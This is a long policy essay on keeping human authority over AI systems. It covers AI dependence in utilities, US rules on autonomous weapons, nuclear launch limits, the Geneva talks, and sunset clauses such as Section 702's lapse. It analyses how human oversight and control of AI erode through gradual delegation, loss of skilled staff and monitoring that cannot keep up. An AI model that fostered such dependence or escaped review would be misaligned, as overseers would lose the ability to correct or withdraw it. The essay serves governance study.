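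### What an envelope cannot limit

An envelope covers only the hazards its designers anticipated, and it usually protects one piece of equipment. The line that disconnected at 4:05:57 in 2003 was badly overloaded but had no short circuit. The relay's third setting responded to the heavy current and low voltage as if there were a distant fault. The relay worked as designed, as did many others that responded the same way over the next few minutes, and together they spread the blackout. Nobody had coordinated the relays' settings to prevent a cascade.

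Better envelopes can reduce this problem. Most of New England kept its power that day, partly because automatic systems there quickly cut off some customers to bring demand down to match supply. People decide in advance which customers these systems cut off first. A chemical vessel is usually safe once it stops, but disconnecting a power line or a city itself causes harm, so a grid needs more careful design.

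Envelopes are much weaker against slow choices that are each permitted. The three lines that failed first in 2003 were within their limits, at 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated maximum, but trees had grown too close to them. Relays can disconnect a line that touches a tree, but they can't ensure that trees are trimmed. FirstEnergy cleared trees on a five-year cycle, as was normal in the industry, and no NERC standard required anything better. Investigators found that a 14-year-old tree had stood in the middle of one line's corridor. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributed the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, and rejected explanations such as a failed alarm processor or a tree touching a line.

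An AI system that plans maintenance, investment or supply could make many choices of this kind. Suppose a city's water company has 100 pumping stations that its staff can run by hand, and needs at least 50 of them to supply the city in an emergency. An AI planning system replaces 12 stations a year with a cheaper type that only the vendor's software can run. Staff can still run 52 by hand after four years, but only 40 after five. Water pressure has always stayed within its permitted range and every purchase has been within budget, yet the company can no longer withdraw the software without cutting off part of the city.

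The company could limit dependence as well as pressure. It might require that staff can always run at least 70 stations by hand, or cap the share of equipment from any one vendor, and track compliance independently of the planning system. These limits would cost money because the company would have to keep buying the more expensive pumps. It would also have to know which slow choices matter. US regulators made tree clearance along major power lines mandatory only after the 2003 blackout showed how much it mattered. Growing dependence on an AI system may cause no accident to learn from until the company tries to operate without the system.

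Human approval suits these choices much better than it suits tripping a relay. A water company replaces pumping stations a few times a year and can take weeks over each decision. The person approving the next replacement would need to know how many stations staff can still run by hand, because the price and quality of a single pump would give her no reason to refuse.

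## What limits apply to AI in military command, and are they holding?

The United States allows its armed forces to use weapons that choose their own targets. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before troops receive them, but no general rule requires a person to approve each attack. During 2026 the Pentagon prepared to give AI systems more initiative in combat, while a Senate committee tried to write some limits into a law that Congress was still negotiating in late November. The limit with the widest support covers only the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

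### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense first issued its policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012. The latest published version is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. If the operator specifies only a model of tank to look for, the weapon is autonomous.

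The Pentagon must approve most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, three of its most senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check the design. The design must account for the risk to people who are not targets, and keep attacks within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those bounds must break off the attack or ask an operator for more input. Before troops receive the weapon, a slightly different group of three checks the test results, the operators' training, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. If the military later changes the algorithms, the mission or the kinds of target so much that the old approval no longer applies, the weapon needs both reviews again.

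Several uses of autonomy fall outside these reviews.

| System | Who selects the target? | Do senior officials review it? |
|---|---|---|
| An attack drone that a pilot steers by video until it hits | The pilot | Probably not, because the directive excludes manually guided munitions |
| A drone that flies itself to a tank the pilot has picked | The pilot | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches | The machine | No, because supervised defence against objects is exempt |
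| A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it finds | The machine | Yes, twice |
| Software that recommends targets to a commander | The commander, from the software's list | Probably not, because the software is not itself a weapon |

The exemption for the ship's gun is easy to defend because a missile may arrive within seconds, the gun fires at objects rather than people, and the sailor can stop it. Leaving out targeting software is harder to justify. A system that proposes 500 targets may affect a war more than a drone that hunts tanks, and automation bias can lead a commander to approve those targets with little scrutiny.

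*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, would treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system itself. That would require a new definition of an autonomous weapon. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers a smaller update, though he also sees the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap.

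The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Any one of four other officials can request the waiver.

### What counts as appropriate human judgement?

The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify when they must exercise it. Suppose a commander checks an area of ten square kilometres for civilians, then sends 100 drones to search it for enemy tanks over the next two hours. The drones may then carry out 100 attacks without further approval. A human-in-the-loop rule would require a person to approve each attack. Under the directive, the commander's one decision at the start could be enough, provided the senior officials had approved the weapon for that use.

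Some flexibility makes sense, because a strike on a town requires more human judgement than firing a missile-defence gun. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the word "appropriate" has lacked a clear definition. The Pentagon therefore decides how much judgement its own weapons need. Experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) read the current version of the policy as encouragement to developers, because it explained the approval process in more detail and forbade nothing.

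Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are, or even whether the panel has ever met. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review, seven years after the Pentagon created it. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, reports that a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons when asked about this in January 2023. The department was still "largely unforthcoming" three years later, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

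### Why the war in Ukraine favours autonomy

A person can approve a drone's attack only while she has a working link to it. In Ukraine both armies jam radio signals heavily, and pilots often lose the video feed in the last few hundred metres, as the drone drops close to the ground. Developers responded with software that locks onto a target the pilot has marked and steers the drone the rest of the way. Under the US directive this drone would be semi-autonomous, because the pilot still chose the target.

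Stronger jamming makes that harder. If the pilot loses contact five kilometres out, before any tank is in view, she has nothing to mark. Her army can give up the attack or let the drone look for a target itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon. The autonomous version might differ only by a software update. Both sides also use a third option, a drone that trails a thin optical fibre back to its pilot. Radio jamming has no effect on the fibre, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it sometimes lets an army counter jamming without delegating the decision.

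The speed of attacks adds to the pressure to automate. Russia has launched hundreds of attack drones at Ukraine in a single night, more than a few crews could stop if they had to steer every interceptor by hand. Interceptors that home in on their own help. Because they target other drones, their mistakes are less likely to kill someone than those of drones that target soldiers.

Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Suppose an army has 1,000 trained pilots who each fly one drone. If software lets each pilot supervise ten, the army can have 10,000 drones in the air, but each drone gets only a tenth of a pilot's attention.

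Most publicly described systems automate the final approach to a target that a person has chosen. These descriptions are only rough evidence of what happens at the front, because manufacturers have reason to exaggerate autonomy and armies have reason to hide it.

### How US policy moved in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on targeting, the official procedure for deciding what US forces fire at. The document was not published, but Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, meaning that a person initiates each action. It envisions a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", known as human on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

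When officers move from approving an AI system's attacks to monitoring them, the attacks they don't have time to check go ahead by default. Suppose a system proposes an attack every 30 seconds and an officer needs two minutes to check one properly. She can check 30 of the 120 proposals each hour. If the system needs her approval, the other 90 attacks happen only if she approves them without checking them, but if she only monitors the system, all 90 go ahead.

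The doctrine also warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may well describe current practice accurately, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't require it, so the Pentagon could change the practice without breaking its own policy. The word "critical" also leaves room for dispute about which decisions count.

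On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the secretary of defense (called the secretary of war in the memorandum) 90 days to update the directive and told him to review the policy every year after that. The memorandum calls for the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, a definition that a human on the loop would satisfy.

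The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive or official account of a delay appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public one, but it may no longer be in force.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the Pentagon about the planned rewrite and asked how it would balance rapid adoption against the danger that an adversary might manipulate autonomous weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops. He also asked whether adversaries might exploit such incidents to deprive the United States of access to bases in allied countries. These military reasons for keeping limits could persuade officers who have little interest in arms control.

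### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence act for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the directive's review process into law and add several duties. Autonomous weapons and military AI would have to:

- let human operators supervise them, and give those operators enough data to do so;
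- include a way to intervene or stop an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This might be more useful than it sounds, since a military can learn from near misses without suffering the harm of an accident.

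The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology, and its draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The main gain would come from putting the limits in a statute, because a secretary of defense can rewrite a directive but needs Congress to change a law. Enforcement looks weaker, because the draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that the weapons work as expected, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

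Jamming would also make it harder to meet a duty to allow intervention, because an operator cannot stop a drone that has lost its link. If drones are programmed to abandon an attack when they lose the link, an enemy with a strong enough jammer can make the whole fleet turn back. If they carry on, the operator loses the ability to intervene when it may be needed most. One compromise is to let a drone carry on only against a target that a person has already chosen. Alternatively, a person could give an autonomous drone a short time limit and a small search area before launch. These authority caps work without a radio link.

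None of this is law yet. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) said Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final act, and called the act's future uncertain. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* also describes negotiators as still working on the text. If they drop the AI provisions, Congress may take them up again. The committee's language largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The committee's Republican majority had already accepted the provisions, so they do not depend on one party.

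### An organisation built to expand autonomy

While Congress debated limits, the Pentagon began setting up a command to spread the technology. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo that sets dates for the next steps, including choosing a commander by 7 January. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned forces.

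The command is still a proposal, but the National Law Review explains that the team behind it can already recommend where the armed forces invest and is testing a faster way to buy equipment. The president can set up the command under existing law. The Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander, and special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation. The Senate committee's draft includes a similar command with narrower purchasing powers. In October the Army told its organisations to speed up delivery of several autonomous systems by fiscal 2028, including "autonomous fires", meaning artillery and similar weapons.

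Project Agincourt matters because of the incentives it creates. A four-star commander whose success depends on delivering unmanned forces quickly will have reasons to argue for looser reviews, and no officer of that rank has the job of defending those reviews. The project does not relax Directive 3000.09, and unmanned forces are not necessarily autonomous, since a person makes every decision for a remotely piloted drone.

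A memo on defences against drones, which Hegseth signed on 28 September, shows how the burden of argument can shift to officials who refuse a request. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. The memo does not change the rules on operational use, and faster approval could save many lives. But if refusing a request takes more paperwork than approving it, reviewers will refuse less often, including in some cases where they should refuse.

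Britain's policy is similarly flexible. In 2022 its Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but accepted that people might provide it by setting a system's parameters in advance. Britain has reportedly debated dropping the requirement that people choose the targets. The effect would depend on what replaced it. People would keep a good deal of control if they limited a system to a small area, a short time and a narrow class of targets, but very little if they switched it on for a whole front.

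### Can a supplier set the limit?

Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed over whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its AI. Anthropic already provided AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, and US forces used them in operations against Iran. But the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon rejected these conditions on 27 February, as Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) recounts.

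Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that humans should make the final decision to use force. More reliable models could resolve the first objection, but the second would apply however good the models became.

The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic in February and March as coercive and unprecedented. The presidential memorandum in June requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that troops depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions that last no more than a year.

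If the Pentagon official was right that the military's AI never selects or strikes targets by itself, Anthropic's condition on weapons would have had little effect on military operations at the time. The argument was mainly about future uses and who should decide on them. The government has a strong case that a private company should not be able to switch off a system in the middle of a battle. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive as they can a president, and the company's restrictions may change with its owners or finances.

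Anthropic's case is stronger on how much a promise of "lawful" use limits the Pentagon. US law does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon writes the directive that governs them, so it still sets most of its own limits. A supplier that can refuse is one more independent check on the chain of command, which matters if someone tries to use AI to seize power. But a supplier can limit only its own models, and the Pentagon can buy from others. A statutory limit would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, without giving a company control over a weapon in use.

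### Why nuclear launch is different

In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. These are political statements, with no inspections or penalties. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, the US Congress also included a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. That policy guides officials but contains no outright ban.

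The Senate committee's draft would add a ban on using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties first sought such a ban in 2023. The ban would not cover using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wants to prohibit in a separate bill.

Even under a complete ban on AI launch decisions, a president could have formal authority but little real authority. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and by the time officials have detected and assessed an attack, the president may have ten minutes or less to decide. If an AI system judges that the attack is real, ranks the possible responses and recommends the first, a president who accepts has made the decision but has had no time to question the system's assessment. People exposed the false missile alarm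 of 1980 by comparing it with other information, but the president's advisers might have nothing to compare if one AI model merged all the warning signals into a single assessment.

Time pressure loosened even this limit during the Cold War. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower secretly authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if the country was under attack and they could not reach him in time. The arrangement, known as predelegation, was meant for a surprise attack that killed the president or cut his communications before he could give an order. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser warned him that a commander might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, still kept versions of the arrangement. The government began declassifying the main documents only decades later.

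Predelegation, like allowing a drone to attack after it loses its link, means deciding beforehand what a subordinate may do if contact fails. The Soviet Union went further towards automation with its Perimeter system, which could pass on launch orders if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership had stopped responding. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to make the final decision. Commanders with predelegated authority and the Perimeter crew could doubt what they were told and hold back, and that possibility would disappear if an AI system replaced them.

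Governments also took back some authority. From 1962 the United States fitted coded locks to nuclear weapons it kept in Europe, so that officers there could not use them without a code from higher command. The locks physically enforced a rule about who may decide, much as a broker's software blocks an order that is too large.

Several features of nuclear launch help explain why a ban on delegating it to AI has wider support than other limits on military AI. The decision is enormous and irreversible, and it is so rare that reserving it for people barely affects daily operations. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike doesn't need to retaliate within seconds, so it gains little from automating the launch. Each government also has a selfish reason to want its rivals to keep people in charge, because a rival's faulty launch system could destroy it. Leaders who promise to keep the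 decision with people are also protecting their own power, whereas a limit on autonomous drones takes a capability away from their armed forces.

A country may not stay confident that it could retaliate after a first strike. If its government came to believe that an enemy could find its submarines or kill its leaders in the first minutes of a war, it would have the same fear that led Eisenhower to predelegate. Measures that make nuclear forces harder to destroy therefore help protect the limit on AI, even if governments adopt them for other reasons.

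### The Geneva talks

No comparable agreement covers autonomous weapons in general. States have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to A News, states agreed at a review conference in November 2026 to spend two years developing an international instrument. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

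The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered it a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Such a treaty would still allow a ship's missile-defence gun. The ICRC also pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee vote the month before.

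Supporters of binding rules argue that a machine cannot be held accountable for a death, and that soldiers may be unable to predict what it will attack. They also fear that cheap autonomous weapons will spread to small armed groups. Some object on moral grounds and would still object if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Guterres has called such weapons "morally repugnant".

The states that invest most in autonomous weapons have been the most reluctant to accept a new binding treaty on them. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* listed the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Britain among ten countries that had consistently resisted calls for one up to 2023. The United States has argued that the law of war already covers these weapons and that precise ones could spare civilians. Competition is another reason. The Congressional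 Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that US defence leaders have said they might have to develop such weapons if rivals did.

The argument from existing law is only partly convincing. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians whatever weapon an army uses, but it does not settle how much a commander must know about an attack that a machine will choose an hour later. The worry about rivals is harder to answer because compliance would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone whose pilot chooses the target may look exactly like one that chooses its own. The record-keeping duty in the Senate's draft would help with verification if states agreed to show each other the records.

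The Geneva convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a binding text. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as happened in 1997 with the ban on anti-personnel landmines. Most countries joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. For many years it greatly reduced the use and trade of landmines, even among some countries that hadn't joined. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw because they wanted the option of using mines against a Russian invasion.

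## Can expiry dates and compulsory reviews take authority back?

An approval rule or a cap restricts what an AI system may do with its authority, but the authority lasts until someone withdraws it. An expiry date withdraws it automatically. That can return control to people if they can still do the work when the date arrives, and if the system's permission to operate ends along with the law behind it. Legislatures have put expiry dates on powers for centuries. They have renewed many important powers, often with changes, and have let a few lapse.

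### How a sunset clause changes the default

A review clause requires someone to study a power by a set date, but the power continues if nobody acts afterwards. Under a sunset clause, which can lead to the same report and debate, the power would end.

The difference matters most where passing laws is hard. A US federal law normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, so any one of them can usually keep a permanent power in place by blocking its repeal, or end a power with a sunset clause by blocking its renewal. Elbridge Gerry made this argument in the First Congress during a debate over an import tax, as Gersen (2007) recounts in *Temporary Legislation*, a study of laws that expire.

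The US Constitution also forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit because it forced Congress to vote openly on keeping an army, which gave opponents a chance to warn the public. He thought an army large enough to threaten people's liberties could grow only by "progressive augmentations". A regular vote on an AI system's total authority would guard against the same gradual growth.

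A sunset clause can also make a power easier to grant. Gersen divides the political effort behind a law into the effort to pass it and the effort to defend it afterwards. A temporary law almost certainly takes less effort to pass, but its supporters have to win support for it again when it expires. A minister who could not persuade colleagues to hand benefit decisions to an AI system permanently might persuade them to try it for three years. If the caseworkers leave during those three years, the trial becomes permanent even though nobody has persuaded the minister's colleagues that it should.

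### Laws, approvals and credentials

An expiry date can apply to a law, the approval of a particular system, or the credentials that system uses. Each would have a different effect on an AI system that runs a grid operator's dispatch.

| What expires | Example | What happens the next day |
|---|---|---|
| The law | The statute that lets grid operators use AI for dispatch | Possibly nothing, if existing approvals remain valid |
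| The deployment approval | The regulator's permission for this system at this operator | The operator has to stop using the system or break the rules |
| The credentials | The digital keys that let the system send commands to power stations | The power stations reject its commands |

The system stops when its digital keys expire, even if the operator would rather ignore the deadline. This can cause a blackout if the keys expire at 3 a.m. and no engineer is ready to take over. Many organisations also use software that renews keys automatically, so the expiry date may have no effect. The regulator could require a valid approval for every renewal and let no approval outlast the law. The operator would then switch to manual dispatch a few days before the keys expired.

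### How temporary laws have fared

Gersen collected many examples of temporary laws but did not calculate how often legislatures renew them. Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. It renewed a law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, several times before letting it lapse. In 2006, it renewed most of the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. For 20 years, Japan kept extending or re-enacting "temporary" laws for its textile industry.

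From 1976, about half of US states tried sunsets on a larger scale, passing laws to review agencies or regulations periodically and end those they no longer needed. Enthusiasm soon faded because the reviews took a lot of work and brought uncertain benefits. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen quotes, wrote in 1982 that sunset laws had abolished only trivial regulations. Many states kept their sunset laws anyway. A list reproduced by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, shows 33 states with some form of sunset review in 2010, though Florida dropped its law the following year.

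The Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes the Texas review process, which is one of the more demanding. An agency evaluates itself, the staff of a separate commission analyse it independently, and the commission holds public hearings. The commission then recommends that the legislature continue, reform or abolish the agency. If legislators do nothing, the agency closes. The commission reviewed 13 bodies in 2024 and 2025. Reviews can have an effect even when no agency closes, because the risk of closure gives agencies a strong reason to accept changes. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* therefore treats reviews as a bargaining tool for legislatures.

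Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, used data from 1963 to 2022 to test whether state sunset laws made government more efficient. Quandt's summary, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, reports the most consistent gains from sunsets on whole agencies, though the size of the gains varied between states. Sunsets on individual rules helped only if legislators really reviewed the rules and a rule lapsed unless they acted. Otherwise the dates became "symbolic deadlines". Quandt works for a think tank that promotes the findings, and the study measured efficiency, not control, but the result fits what the mechanism would predict.

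Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, argues that sunset clauses harm the political process and do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Her argument is about how Congress works, so it applies less directly to a regulator that renews permits.

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal of a temporary law depends on the permanent policy that would apply if it lapsed, and on whether certain key legislators could accept that policy. For an AI system, the equivalent of the permanent policy is usually human operation, so renewal is almost certain once human operation has become unworkable.

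### What happened to Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a revealing case because the US government depends on it heavily. It let intelligence agencies make US phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. They also collected messages from Americans in contact with those targets, and the FBI could search for these without a warrant.

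Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new date each time it renewed the power. Congress generally made its changes to the law through these renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. Apart from short extensions, Congress renewed the law unchanged in 2012 and with changes in 2018 and 2024.

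CyberScoop counted 56 changes in the last of these renewals. It wrote the FBI's approval procedures for searching Americans' data into law, but also widened the range of companies that had to cooperate. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports FBI figures of 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The true number may be higher. In March 2026 a court reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approval and records the law required.

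The 2024 renewal ran until April 2026. After a five-year extension failed, Congress extended the power by ten days (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026) and then by about six weeks. On 11 June the House rejected a further short extension by 198 votes to 218. The immediate reason was an appointment and had little to do with surveillance. *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026) reports that the parties had been close to a deal until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, who had no national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. The power lapsed on 12 June, for the first time since 2008.

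Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders issued before the lapse stay in force until their own expiry dates. The surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027, according to the Brennan Center, which campaigns for reform. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) notes that companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day. The nine months between the lapse and the end of collection prevented an abrupt stop but also removed much of the pressure on Congress to decide.

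The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warning before the lapse that losing the power would "significantly impair U.S. security". Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, later testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. But the agencies have not yet had to work without the power, so his testimony doesn't refute the warning. After March they would generally need a court order for each target, based on evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They could hardly prepare 350,000 of those applications. Two Senate committee chairmen have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary, which could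 restore part of the expired power.

By early December Congress had still not renewed Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes efforts to add the renewal to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably reform Section 702, took office. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports that more than two dozen groups urged Congress to keep the renewal out of any must-pass bill, because including it would prevent open debate and votes on reforms. Legislators also lacked a published version of the court's critical March ruling. The government had missed a legal deadline of 13 September to release the ruling or a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

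In 18 years, Congress renewed the power once unchanged and twice with changes, and let it lapse once, though collection continued. The expiry dates gave critics regular chances to win limits they might never have won under a permanent law, but have not yet led Congress to take the power back.

### Why a late review leaves no real choice

Suppose a grid operator with 100 engineers who can run dispatch by hand gives the job to an AI system. It then stops training new engineers, and 20% of those who remain leave each year. It has 80 engineers after one year, 64 after two, 51 after three and 33 after five. If it needs 60 to cover every shift, it loses the ability to dispatch by hand a little more than two years after the handover.

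A review after one year would give the board a real choice. After three years the operator would be nine engineers short, and after five years it would be 27 short. Even a review that starts after two years could be too late, because if it takes six months, only 57 engineers will remain when the board votes.

Frequent renewals alone do not prevent the loss of trained staff. If the board renews the grant every year but replaces no one who leaves, it will have 51 engineers at the third annual vote, the same number as at a single review after three years. At each renewal, the board therefore has to restore the number of trained staff as well as count them. Headcount also overstates the board's ability to take authority back, because the engineers who stay will lose practice.

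*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies a similar argument to whole governments. Procedures for challenging AI decisions need capable people, so they are least useful once delegation has eroded that capability. In Sahoo's simulation, such procedures delayed the loss of control by years but did not prevent it. The simulation is highly simplified, so its timings are not forecasts. The result also depends on the assumption that institutions keep choosing not to rebuild lost capability.

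### Reviews and time limits in AI policy

Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. No AI system loses its permission to operate if the Commission reports late or finds a serious problem. Four years is also long enough for the grid operator to go from 100 engineers to 41. But the rules under review restrict AI, so it is an advantage that they stay in force if nobody acts.

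Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These are frequent enough to catch a decline in staff early, if auditors look for one. Whether an audit returns any authority to people depends on what happens after a bad result. A failed or missing audit would work like a sunset clause if it automatically suspended the system's approval. If the audit only produced a report, someone would still have to persuade others to withdraw approval.

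The Pentagon's September 2026 memo on defences against drones shows how time limits can speed up approval, although it is not an AI rule. ExecutiveGov reports that officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Troops can then use the equipment while officials complete the longer-term documentation. If an official does not respond to a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the defense secretary's office. The department's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, sets no maximum length for an interim approval and no limit on how often officials may renew it.

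Interim approval before a full review may be reasonable when drones are already attacking bases. But once troops have trained with a system and rely on it, withdrawing it over a problem is much harder than refusing it at the start. An interim approval would be safer if it ended on a fixed date and officials could not extend it until the full review was complete.

### Making expiry dates work

The first term should be short enough that people can still take over when it ends. For the grid operator that means about a year. If the number of trained engineers holds steady, later terms can be longer.

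The people who want to renew the grant should also have to prove their case. They could have to publish the system's errors, its savings and the number of staff able to replace it, and then win a separate vote. A tie or a missing report would end the grant. The AI Act sets the opposite default. The Commission's power to amend parts of the act lasts five years but renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects.

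Neither the vendor nor the department that uses the system is well placed to judge it impartially, so Texas has separate staff check each agency's self-evaluation. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US federal agencies, check the results of major regulations against the original cost and benefit estimates. A similar reviewer could compare an AI system's results with what its supporters promised. The Section 702 dispute suggests that the reviewer should also have to publish the findings before the vote.

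Before each renewal, people should do the work without the AI system for a trial period. The grid operator could start with one region on a quiet night and build up to a full week that includes the evening peaks. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás has studied sunset clauses together with experimental legislation, which tries out a rule on a limited scale for a fixed time and then evaluates it. The trial period would be this kind of experiment and would test any claim that the system is indispensable. If the engineers could not cope, switching the system off on the expiry date would be reckless. The regulator could instead grant one six-month extension on condition that the operator hires and trains people to do the work.

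One drawback of expiry dates and compulsory reviews is uncertainty. Some phone companies warned in 2026 that they might stop cooperating if Section 702 lapsed, because they feared legal liability. Uncertainty can also discourage investment. Suppose a contract earns a vendor $10 million a year, and the vendor values each year's income 10% less than the previous year's. Under the formula Gersen uses, a permanent contract is worth $100 million today and a three-year contract only $27.1 million. The vendor therefore has less reason to lobby for the shorter contract, but also less reason to spend money improving the system. If the vendor expects every renewal to be automatic, the three-year contract is worth close to $100 million too.

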